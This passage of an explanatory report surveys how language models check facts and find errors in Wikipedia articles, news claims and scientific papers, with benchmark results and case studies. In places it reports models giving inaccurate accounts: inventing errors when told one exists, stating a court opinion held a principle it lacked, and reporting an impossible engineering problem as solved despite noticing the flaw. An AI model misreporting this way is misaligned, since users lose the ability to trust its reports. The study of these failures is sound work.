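Other systems do more at the fourth step. ClaimCheck (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) summarises what it finds and can search again before giving a verdict. It was right on 76.4% of claims in AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that people can check on the web. It uses a very small language model, Qwen3-4B, yet it beat earlier systems that used GPT-4o and other much larger models. A careful search procedure can therefore make up for some of a model's weakness.

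### Errors in Wikipedia's best articles

In October 2025, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that he had been asking GPT-5 to find errors in Wikipedia pages and that almost every page had at least one. Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, tested this in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025). He used the hardest material he could think of, Wikipedia's "featured articles", which make up only 0.1% of articles and have passed a review for accuracy, completeness, neutrality and style.

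For 31 days, Bayer gave GPT-5 a link to that day's article and Brown's exact request, "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page". GPT-5 used its extended thinking mode and often consulted dozens of web pages. Bayer then looked into each alleged error himself.

| Bayer's verdict | Alleged errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, which he corrected | 35 | 63% |
| Real error, not yet corrected | 3 | 5% |
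| Not an error | 13 | 23% |
| Could not settle | 4 | 7% |
| An error only on one reading of the article | 1 | 2% |

Precision was therefore 68% (38 of 56). That is high for articles that experienced editors had already reviewed, and Bayer considered most of the errors serious. But GPT-5 usually named only one or two errors per article, so it could pick the ones it was surest of. Its precision might be lower if it had to list every error.

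GPT-5 alleged an error in all 31 articles, as the prompt demanded. In three of them, Bayer could not confirm any of its allegations.

The experiment did not measure recall, because nobody knows how many errors the articles contained. The true number could be much higher than 38. Semnani and colleagues found that at least 3.3% of claims across Wikipedia contradict something else in the encyclopedia. At that rate, an article with 300 claims would contain about ten such claims, while GPT-5 found an average of 1.2 real errors per article. This comparison is rough, because featured articles are probably more accurate than the rest of Wikipedia and some contradictions come from errors in the other article. But it shows why correcting one error does not necessarily leave an article free of errors.

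### A vandal, a template and a misread source

One of the real errors was in the article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper. A summary box listed 70 floors, but the article's text and an outside authority on tall buildings both listed 67. Bayer traced the mistake to apparent vandalism in 2020. He found that the same anonymous editor had damaged another article, where the change had also survived for more than five years.

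GPT-5 could have detected this error without searching, because the article contradicted itself. The same is true of at least four other confirmed errors, including a distance given as "5 miles (10 kilometres)". In such cases, search helps mainly by showing which version is right.

Detecting other errors required outside evidence. An article about a 2019 snooker tournament stated that Neil Robertson had "required four snookers" in the second-last frame of the final. GPT-5 found match reports that put the number at one. A week before the article appeared on the main page, someone tidying the prose had changed "foul shots" to "four snookers", apparently after misreading "foul" as "four". A model working from memory would have little chance of catching this error, since few texts record such a detail.

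The answer about 70 Pine Street also contained a false alarm. GPT-5 reported that the page didn't give the building's cost in today's money, but the figure was there when Bayer opened the page. Wikipedia calculates it with a template, a short piece of code, and GPT-5 apparently received the page without the result. Bayer attributes four of the 13 false alarms to faults like this in how OpenAI's software reads web pages. Someone who pastes in plain text would probably avoid these faults.

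GPT-5 also misread a source. The article on the video game *Terraria* cited a news story for the claim that the game had sold 64 million copies. GPT-5 objected that the story was about a different game, *The Witcher 3*, but the story also mentioned *Terraria* and gave the same sales figure.

One unsettled case shows how hard it can be to weigh conflicting sources. The article on the red-billed quelea, an African bird, stated that people had introduced it to the island of Réunion in 2000. GPT-5 put the first sighting in 2002 and cited a scientific paper. As Bayer reads it, the paper claims only the first photographs of the bird's breeding colours, and other sources describe a colony in 2001. The article's date may have come from an editing slip, since one editor had written "in 2000-s", perhaps meaning the whole decade, and another had changed it to "in 2000". GPT-5 may have been right that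 the article was wrong, but a reader who accepted its correction would have introduced a wrong date.

### What other editors disputed

Several Wikipedia editors praised the experiment in the comments on Bayer's article, but some objected to its methods and its headline.

One editor objected that GPT-5 relies on what it can find online, although the best sources on many historical subjects are printed books. The editor pointed to the article on John Bullock Clark, a Confederate politician. GPT-5 had correctly flagged that the article gave two different dates for the end of Clark's term. But a book on the subject contradicts its second allegation, that Clark had served only in the second session of the congress. GPT-5 had based that allegation on other Wikipedia pages, and Bayer thinks it may have misread a symbol in one of them. He had already marked the allegation as wrong.

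In another article, on an ancient siege of Tunis, GPT-5 rejected a date because the Greek historian Polybius does not give it. The date came from a modern book that GPT-5 probably could not open.

A related worry was that websites often copy from Wikipedia, including its mistakes. A model that finds a false date on three such sites may treat the date as confirmed, even though all three copied it from the article the model is checking.

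Some editors also called the headline misleading because Bayer had tested 31 of more than 6,800 featured articles. If those 31 had been chosen at random, the share of all featured articles with an error would still be between about 75% and 97%, so the small sample size alone does not undermine the result. The stronger objection was that the sample was not random. The editors who choose articles for the main page aim for variety and tend to pick recently promoted ones, so the 31 articles may differ from the rest.

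The sharpest dispute was over the groat, an old British fourpenny coin. The article said that a new threepenny coin had the same diameter as the groat and that "the two coins could not co-exist". GPT-5 flagged this claim on the grounds that both had circulated from 1845 to 1855. Bayer found the objection a bit nitpicky but accepted it, and changed the sentence to say that the similarity "may have been a reason" for the end of the groat.

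An editor who reviewed the source replied that the original sentence was not an error. The editor read it as saying that the coins were incompatible, as the source also stated, and that people needed time to find that out. The editor added that Bayer's correction introduced a mistake, because "may have" expressed a doubt that was not in the source. Counting this allegation as a false alarm would lower the share of articles with an error from 90% to 87%, and precision from 68% to 66%. The change is small, but it shows that the count of "real" errors depends on how one person reads a sentence.

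### Searching one encyclopedia

CLAIRE, the system Semnani and colleagues built to find contradictions in Wikipedia, searches only Wikipedia, so it does not have to assess which websites are reliable. However, it can only show that two passages disagree, not which one is right.

CLAIRE takes one fact at a time and searches a copy of the English Wikipedia from November 2024. It uses the results to choose the next search, for up to ten steps. It can also tell apart two people with the same name, or use a language model to explain a technical term. Finally, it scores how likely the fact is to contradict something else, from 0 to 1.

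CLAIRE flagged 44 of the 700 facts in the random sample described earlier. Nearly half of those flags were false alarms, although its false-alarm rate was only about 3%. Its recall is unknown because it may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts.

The researchers also built a harder test, WikiCollide, with 955 facts from important Wikipedia articles. They kept only facts for which a first search had found possibly conflicting evidence, and people then determined that about a third were contradicted. On the test half of this set, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1%, which means it scores a random contradicted fact higher than a random uncontradicted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a fixed cut-off, 69.3% of its verdicts were right, compared with 59% for calling every fact consistent.

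A simpler system that searched once before giving a verdict had an AUROC of 73.0%, so repeated searching added only about two points. Both systems used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably do better.

Many of CLAIRE's mistakes came from missing context. It treated a rounded number and an exact one as a contradiction, mixed up people with the same name, and compared facts from different years. It also flagged cases where scholars disagree. A human editor would quickly recognise many of these mistakes, which is why the researchers intended CLAIRE to assist editors.

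The researchers tested CLAIRE with eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident using it. The group was small, however, and the researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several contradictions. On an ordinary article, an editor might spend more of the time dismissing false alarms.

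### What search improves and what it makes worse

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) tests what search adds by having GPT-4o check the same claims with and without it. The researchers had two language models write 92 news stories from prompts that contained something false, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts or the wrong date for a tennis final. They then extracted the claims by hand and looked up which were true.

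Working from memory, GPT-4o did much better on national and international news than on local news. It failed to give a correct and properly justified verdict on 39% of the claims in national stories and 80% of those in local ones. In most of these failures, it gave no verdict. It also did better on lasting facts, such as a tennis player's nationality, than on events. Yao and colleagues suggest that well-known and stable facts appear more often in the training text.

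For the search-assisted check, the researchers entered each claim into Google and gave GPT-4o up to five of the results. They did this for the 697 claims from stories that GPT-4o had written.

| GPT-4o's verdict | 165 true claims, from memory | 165 true claims, with search | 532 false claims, from memory | 532 false claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
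| None | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

Overall, search raised the share of correct verdicts from 50% to 71%, but all of the improvement came from false claims. On true claims, GPT-4o was right less often with search than without it, and it wrongly rejected six times as many of them.

When most claims in a text are true, search can help a model catch more errors but also raise many more false alarms. Suppose a document makes 200 claims and 5 are wrong. At the rates in this experiment, GPT-4o would catch about 2 of the 5 from memory and raise about 5 false alarms. With search, it would catch 3 or 4 and raise about 28 false alarms. Precision would fall from 29% to 11%, even though search made the model much more accurate on the researchers' mix of claims.

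GPT-4o gave 92 wrong verdicts when using search. Of these, 55 came from irrelevant results, 27 from faulty reasoning and 10 from searches that returned nothing. When a search returned nothing, GPT-4o often gave a verdict anyway. The researchers think the empty results led it to guess that the claim was false.

That guess was usually right here, because three-quarters of the claims were false. It is also reasonable for some events. If a volcano had erupted in Massachusetts, thousands of pages would mention it, so finding none is strong evidence against the claim. But a free party in a local park may have happened even if no page mentions it. A model that treats a lack of search results the same way in both cases will flag many true details that only the author knew.

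GPT-4o is an old model, and one query with five short results is a weak form of search. GPT-5 consulted far more pages in Bayer's experiment, and current systems can also read whole pages and search again. But a stronger model does not necessarily detect that its evidence is poor. The much newer Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same weakness in the experiment described earlier, where it was far less accurate with poor search results than with no evidence.

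### Claims less than a day old

News is even harder to check because the deciding evidence may not exist yet. To test RealTiCheck on such claims, Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old. Both the program and the fact-checkers had to decide whether the evidence available at the time supported each claim.

Two of the professionals judged each of the 174 claims. They reached different verdicts on 47, so no program could have agreed with both on those claims, and the researchers asked a third professional.

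RealTiCheck's results depended on what share of the evidence had to support a claim before it marked the claim as supported. At a threshold of 75%, the claims it marked as supported were actually supported 88% of the time. A threshold of 25% gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 83% for supported claims. On the 127 claims where the first two fact-checkers agreed, F1 reached 87%.

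These scores are less impressive than they look. Sprawdzam To reports from the study's tables that, at one setting, the fact-checkers found support for 84% of the claims RealTiCheck marked as supported and about 70% of those it marked as unsupported. If these figures cover all 174 claims, between 70% and 84% of the claims were supported. A program that marked every claim as supported would therefore have an F1 of 82% to 91%, about as good as RealTiCheck's 83%.

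If a user treats "not supported" as a flag, only about 30% of the flags at this setting were correct. The program may still save time by finding relevant articles for a journalist to read before deciding. But even a relevant article can mislead the program, for example if it confirms that a protest took place but doesn't give the number of protesters.

The right answer can also change over time. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a rumour that a bridge has closed, which the authorities confirm an hour later. A checker that found no support before the confirmation was right, but its verdict is now out of date. Bayer's articles rarely had this problem, because most of their subjects were old enough for reliable sources to exist.

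Yet models can struggle even when the deciding evidence has been online for years. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American website PolitiFact had already checked. Reasoning hardly helped, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so a model could recognise a falsehood and still choose the wrong rating. Giving the models selected evidence was more promising, which suggests that finding the right page was a large part of the problem.

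### Chatbots, photographs and professional fact-checkers

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has tested chatbots on claims it was about to debunk. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article on it, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Many of the errors involved more than one chatbot.

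In one of the errors that concerned text, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. As evidence, it linked to fake news articles of the kind that Full Fact often debunks.

Publishing a fact-check often helped. Every chatbot that had judged a fake picture of an aeroplane window to be real gave the right answer afterwards. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that Mamdani was the mayor. Some Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from a space mission as real after the fact-check appeared.

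These results do not give an error rate, because Full Fact lists the errors without the total number of questions. OpenAI and Google also objected that the reporters had used developer interfaces rather than the products most people use. Google added that the models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were probably already online, so the result is weak evidence of how the website would have handled the claims when they were new.

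Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned photographs or videos, so the errors are poor evidence about checking text. But they are directly relevant to a much more optimistic account, Mike Caulfield's *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), which describes an AI agent that checked 82 photographs from the social network X in one night, without supervision. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, had first tuned the agent on about 200 examples.

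One photograph supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game together in 2004. The agent found an interview indicating that they first met around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not go on sale until June 2005. In another case, the agent traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a genuine photograph from a film set, in which he wore something else.

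Caulfield calls the results brilliant and predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. Full Fact concludes that chatbots may be a useful starting point but cannot replace fact-checkers.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Full Fact's reporters asked general-purpose chatbots one question about claims that were often new, while Caulfield's specialised agent ran overnight, and many of the photographs it checked were variations on old fakes that someone had already debunked. We can't tell from either account how often such a system is wrong, because Caulfield shows a few successes and Full Fact lists failures. Caulfield also writes that the agent's work "requires human validation". For example, the agent could not read the hidden watermark that some AI companies put in their pictures, so Caulfield checked for it by hand on a couple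 of photographs, which took about 30 seconds.

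## Can models find mistakes in scientific papers?

Language models can find real mistakes in published papers, including some that invalidate a main result, but a single check rarely finds them all. In tests from 2026, the best systems caught 71% to 81% of planted errors, while two small models built for peer review caught fewer than 3%.

### Errors that the paper itself reveals

In 2024, a study of black plastic kitchen utensils estimated that people might take in 34,700 nanograms of a flame retardant a day. It compared this with a safe limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, but miscalculated the limit for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms instead of 420,000. The estimated intake was therefore about 8% of the limit, not 83%. The mistake inspired the Black Spatula Project, in which volunteers use language models to look for similar errors in other papers.

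Correcting the date in the Tokyo passage requires knowing what happened in 2021, but a reader can find the error about the utensils by multiplying. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of other errors that a reader can check from the page. One paper states that a program ran for 500 steps, but one of its tables lists 1,000. Another wrongly assumes that the product of two matrices of a certain kind is always of the same kind. Most papers present their proofs in ordinary prose, which a program like Coq cannot check, so a model has to judge each step itself.

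Catching other errors requires outside knowledge. One paper in the same study described a dataset as having 30 million pairs of items, when it has about 0.3 million. GPT-5 caught this without a search tool, so it must have learned the real size in training.

Some problems appear only when someone repeats the work. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had an AI agent redo calculations from 111 physics papers. The agent raised substantive concerns about roughly 42% of the papers without being asked to criticise them. It raised 85 of its 88 criticisms only after running a calculation, so a model that only reads a paper would probably miss most problems of this kind.

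### Judging a model's own flags

Bianchi and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-5 twice. The model first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations. It then rechecks each one, removes apparent false alarms, and marks as "substantive" any mistake that could change a result or confuse a typical reader. The researchers told it to ignore matters of opinion, such as whether a paper is original.

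The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. To measure its precision, they judged by hand all 316 flags in 60 papers where the checker had marked at least one mistake as substantive. They confirmed 263 of the flags as mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. They considered 86 of those mistakes substantive, or about 27% of all 316 flags.

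One of the most serious mistakes was in a 2020 paper on control theory. The paper compared a rule that always picks one particular action with a rule that picks at random from a continuous range. Its proof relied on a ratio between the two that does not exist, and this error invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

Many false alarms came from the software that converted the papers to text. In one case, it dropped a square root sign, and GPT-5 flagged the resulting formula as wrong. GPT-5 also rejected one paper's use of the letter Z for a quantity that other authors usually call something else, even though the paper defined the letter clearly.

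The precision of 83.2% may not hold for papers in general, because the researchers chose papers that appeared to contain a serious mistake and judged the checker's flags themselves. Precision also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. To estimate that, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. The checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics, where it found 66.7%, and worst on references to the wrong equation, table or figure, where it found 53.8%.

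If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain between six and seven mistakes, and the checker would find about four. This estimate is rough because real mistakes may be easier or harder to find than the planted ones.

Asking whether a paper has errors is not very useful when most papers contain some mistake. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, found "clear errors" in almost every article it read from eight journals. Even if the model was right, its answers would not help a reader decide which articles to distrust.

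The checker was less reliable at correcting mistakes than at finding them. It suggested fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes it had found, and the researchers judged 157 of the fixes to be correct, which is about 65% of the 240 mistakes.

### Errors that authors admitted

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) started from known errors instead. Their test, SPOT, contains 83 papers from ten scientific fields, with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The errors led to 59 corrections and 32 retractions. They include faulty equations and proofs, images reused as if they showed different things, and numbers that differ between the text and a table.

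The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a listed error. With four attempts at each paper, it found 37.8% of the errors at least once. The results varied widely by type of error. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, which was much worse at mathematics, found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

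SPOT counts every flag that does not match a listed error as false, even if it points to a real but unreported mistake. Son and colleagues think such cases are very unlikely. Experts who studied the models' answers in mathematics and materials science found misunderstandings typical of students. But most papers in the study by Bianchi and colleagues contained several minor mistakes, so some of o3's unmatched flags may well have been right.

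Newer models do better on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SPOT's 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) in a single attempt. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found 26 (89.7%) using the same model.

PAT splits a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the harder ones and then merges the results. It can also test a claim instead of just reading the argument for it. In a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in advanced mathematics, Gemini on its own accepted a false statement, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

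Jayaram and colleagues list these scores beside o3's 21.1%, which exaggerates the progress. The older score covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images that o3 never found. Given four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. The new test was also more lenient than the original, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. Newer models may also have seen the public retraction notices in training. The researchers do not report what share of PAT's flags on these papers were wrong.

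### Planting errors that break a claim

Known errors are scarce, and confirming them takes a lot of work. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *FLAWS* by having Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 plant 713 errors in papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Each error had to invalidate one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out superficial changes.

Five models then had to quote the passages most likely to contain an error, most suspicious first. GPT 5 did best, with the planted error among its top three passages in 19.2% of papers and among its top ten in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had planted 448 of the errors, did worst, with the error among its top ten in 19.8% of papers.

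Most of GPT 5's guesses missed the planted error. If it made all ten guesses and at most one was right, fewer than 4% were correct. As in SPOT, a guess that missed the planted error could still have found a real one. Xi and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers to reduce this problem, but peer review does not remove every mistake.

### How 83% and 21% can both be right

| | *To Err Is Human* | SPOT | *FLAWS* |
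|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors counted** | The model's flags, which people then judged | 91 errors that authors had acknowledged | 713 errors that models had planted |
| **Best result** | 83.2% of flags correct | 21.1% of errors found | 39.1% of errors found in ten guesses |
| **What it measures well** | Precision | Recall on errors serious enough to correct or retract | Recall on errors that break a main claim |
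| **Main weakness** | Cannot count missed errors without a separate test | Cannot tell whether other flags are right | Planted errors may differ from real ones |

Suppose a paper contains 20 mistakes, mostly minor, and its authors later publish a correction for one of them. A checker flags five passages, and four of the flags are right. An expert who judges the flags would report a precision of 80%.

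A test like SPOT would have only the corrected mistake in its answer key. If the checker is equally likely to find any of the 20 mistakes, it has a 20% chance of finding that one. Over many such papers, the checker would score 20% on recall and only 4% on precision, because the test would count its other correct flags as false alarms.

A model can also raise its precision by flagging only the mistakes it is surest of, but this does not help it find a particular subtle error. GPT-5 may have done this with the Wikipedia articles. The second step in the checker by Bianchi and colleagues is similar, since it can remove flags but not add them.

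The example's figures are close to o3's, but they do not show that o3's unmatched flags were right. The flags that people confirmed came from GPT-5, a newer model, and concerned only AI papers. The three tests also used errors of different difficulty. Still, the example shows why a model whose flags are 83% correct does not necessarily find 83% of errors.

### Planted errors in 2026

In three more recent tests, researchers planted errors in papers from several fields. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subjects, from genomics to econometrics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used papers from astrophysics and machine learning.

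| Test | Papers | Best system | Errors found by the best | Errors found by the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 12.3% |
| Litvak | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 30% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 15 | Skepthical | 70.6% | 1.1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 15 | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% | 1.7% |

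OpenAIReview is an open-source program from a laboratory in Chicago, not from OpenAI. It reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, which helps it find contradictions between distant parts. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software for checking sums and algebra.

Detailed instructions helped models find many more errors. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 11.9% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Detailed instructions on what to check raised this to 37.3%. They also raised the share found by Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, from 28.8% to 61.0%. With the short request, Claude Code read the paper and replied. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers and formulas,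 and found 91.1% of the numerical errors, more than any other system in the astrophysics test.

Tools also helped with checking citations, but only where the models had not already learned the literature. Skepthical, which always reads the cited paper, found 46.7% of the misrepresented sources in astrophysics papers, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. On machine-learning papers, three systems that relied on memory did at least as well as Skepthical.

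The hardest errors to catch were omissions. When Litvak pooled the findings of every system, they covered 93 of the 100 planted errors. The seven that every system missed were deletions. For instance, one paper no longer stated that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission.

Scores like these depend heavily on who plants the errors. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the errors, and the later set was harder largely because it included deletions. Planting can also leave clues. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people read 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into papers, and the readers judged that 34% of the contradictions did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. Some planted changes may not be errors at all. When Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 40 of their planted errors by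 hand, they judged 33 valid, two invalid and five unclear.

Human reviewers also miss many planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The errors and papers were different from those used to test models, so this does not show that current models are better than people.

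### False alarms on papers without planted errors

GPT-5.5 found 71 of Litvak's 100 errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false flags by also running each system on the original papers. They counted a flag as false only if it was clearly wrong, and left out unclear cases. By this measure, about 3% of Skepthical's flags on astrophysics papers and 4% on machine-learning papers were false. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions raised 69 flags, of which nine (13%) were false.

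Flags about mathematics were much less reliable than flags about general issues such as typos and contradictions. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical flags were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of the general ones. So readers should be more cautious about a reported flaw in a proof than about a report of inconsistent numbers.

These rates are less certain than the precision Bianchi and colleagues measured, because language models and other software judged the flags. A part of Skepthical itself judged the flags about mathematics, which could have biased the results in Skepthical's favour.

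### Authors who check before they submit

Authors can judge flags on their own papers more easily than most readers can. Google offered authors a free PAT review before two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions using an earlier Gemini model. Jayaram and colleagues then surveyed the authors.

| Authors who said that... | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
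|---|---|---|
| the review was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| its comments were mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| it found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| they ran new experiments because of it | not reported | 31% |

One author said PAT found a bug the team had missed for months, and that fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages. The survey measures what authors thought of the tool, not its precision or recall. The 857 replies came from a much larger group, and authors who had a good experience may have been more likely to answer.

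More than nine in ten authors in the survey found PAT helpful, but over a third at each conference did not rate its comments as mostly factual. Authors complained that it treated recent dates as mistakes, misread PDF files and rejected valid proofs.

OpenAIReview has a public website where users can vote on individual comments. Nguyen and colleagues counted 407 positive votes and 283 negative ones. They used a language model to sort the negative votes by likely reason, and checked a sample by hand. About 39% of the negative votes were on false alarms, 17% on trivial points, and 22% on comments that seemed correct but that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these figures do not measure the tool's precision.

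### Old errors in reference databases

Scientists copy values from handbooks and databases, so one wrong entry can spread to many papers. Automatic searches for such errors began before today's language models existed. *Corrected values for boiling points and enthalpies of vaporization of elements* (2011) followed earlier work in which the same researchers used neural networks to detect errors in handbooks.

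Language models can also check a database entry against the paper it came from. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) describes an audit of 73 entries in a database of methods for reading genetic material. Claude Code proposed corrections, a human curator decided whether to accept the important ones, and an ordinary program made the approved changes. In one confirmed error, the database described a six-letter stretch of DNA as a tag for individual molecules, but according to the original paper, it identified the well of the laboratory plate that a sample came from.

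The original paper can also be wrong. In another entry, the source printed a 57-letter DNA sequence, but its diagram required a 58th letter at the start. The curators kept the longer version and recorded the conflict. When a correction fails in *LitMOF* (2025), a system that corrects a database of porous crystals, a language model considers whether the paper itself misnamed the compound before recommending what to try next.

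## Does checking escape the faults of generation?

Checking is subject to the faults of generation because a model's report on a text is itself generated text. Suppose a model flags 2020 as the wrong year for the Tokyo Games, changes it to 2021, attributes the delay to the pandemic, and cites the organisers' final report as confirmation. The model can invent the error, the correction, the reason or the source.

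A model's check can be partly right and partly wrong. In Bayer's experiment, GPT-5 may have been right to doubt the date given for a bird's arrival on Réunion, but the paper it cited did not support the date it proposed instead. A model can also invent a reason for approving a claim, as GPT-5 did when it said that a page of a court opinion contained a principle that was not there.

### Asking for an error

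Bayer used the request "Find at least one error". If the text has no errors, a model can follow this request only by inventing one.

Suppose a model is told to name exactly one error in each text and always does. If *p* is the share of texts that contain an error, and *q* is the chance that the model picks a real error in such a text, its precision is *pq*, which can't exceed *p*. This limit hardly matters for Wikipedia articles if nine in ten contain an error. But if only 10 of 1,000 newspaper articles contain one, at least 990 of the model's 1,000 flags are false. Iwamoto and colleagues let GPT-5.4 leave a text unmarked, and at the rates they measured, it would raise about 100 false alarms on the same 1,000 articles.

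A model asked "Is this correct?" may approve the text too readily. GPT 5.4 accepted 36% of the false records in the experiment by Davidson and colleagues. Small additions to a question also affect the results. In the test by Fox and colleagues, also asking whether a clinical text was complete raised the false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points. Telling GPT-5 to correct only what was clearly wrong reduced false alarms in the test by Myles and colleagues. These experiments used different texts and models, so they don't show how the wordings would rank on the same error-free text.

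A request can also hide a flaw by assuming there is none, like the question about Moses and the Ark. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tests this with problems that have no solution. Going by its title, a model's final verdict can leave out a problem it noticed along the way.

The researchers gave models the problems with and without a warning. The warning changed both the instruction and the field in which the model reported the problem's status, so they also tested the two changes separately on five models. They paired impossible problems with closely matched solvable ones, which reveals whether a model rejects everything after a warning. Tests of error-finding prompts need the same kind of control, because a prompt that catches more errors may only make the model more likely to flag any text, correct or not.

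The layout of a text can also affect a model's judgment. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, a November 2026 article about a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, GPT-4o often reversed its judgment of which answer was better when researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. Across five features of presentation, it reversed 28.6% of its judgments on average. GPT-4o is an old model, and choosing the better answer is partly a matter of taste, so judgments about whether a date is right may be more stable.

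### The same mistake from someone else

People often ask a chatbot to check its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model's response to a mistake depends on who appears to have made it. One item asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and gives the answer as 3. When the wrong answer is in the user's message, the model replies that the sum is actually 2. When Tsui instead writes the wrong answer into the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue, it ends the reply without correcting the mistake.

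The question and the error are identical in both versions, so a model that corrects only the user's mistake must have known enough to correct its own. Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − *s* ÷ *u*

where *s* is the share of items on which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply, and *u* is the share when the error is in the user's message. The blind spot is 0 if the error's place makes no difference and 1 if the model never corrects itself. It is negative if the model corrects itself more often than it corrects the user.

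The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that do not reason before answering. This table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Items | Error in the model's own reply | Same, with "Wait" added after the error | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions, such as 1 + 1 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics with planted errors | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
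| Harder mathematics with errors that models had made | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Commercial models had the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, corrected 99.7% of the one-step errors in a user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In the usual collections of example answers, the median answer has no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. The model also improved at correcting mathematical errors, although almost none of the examples were mathematical.

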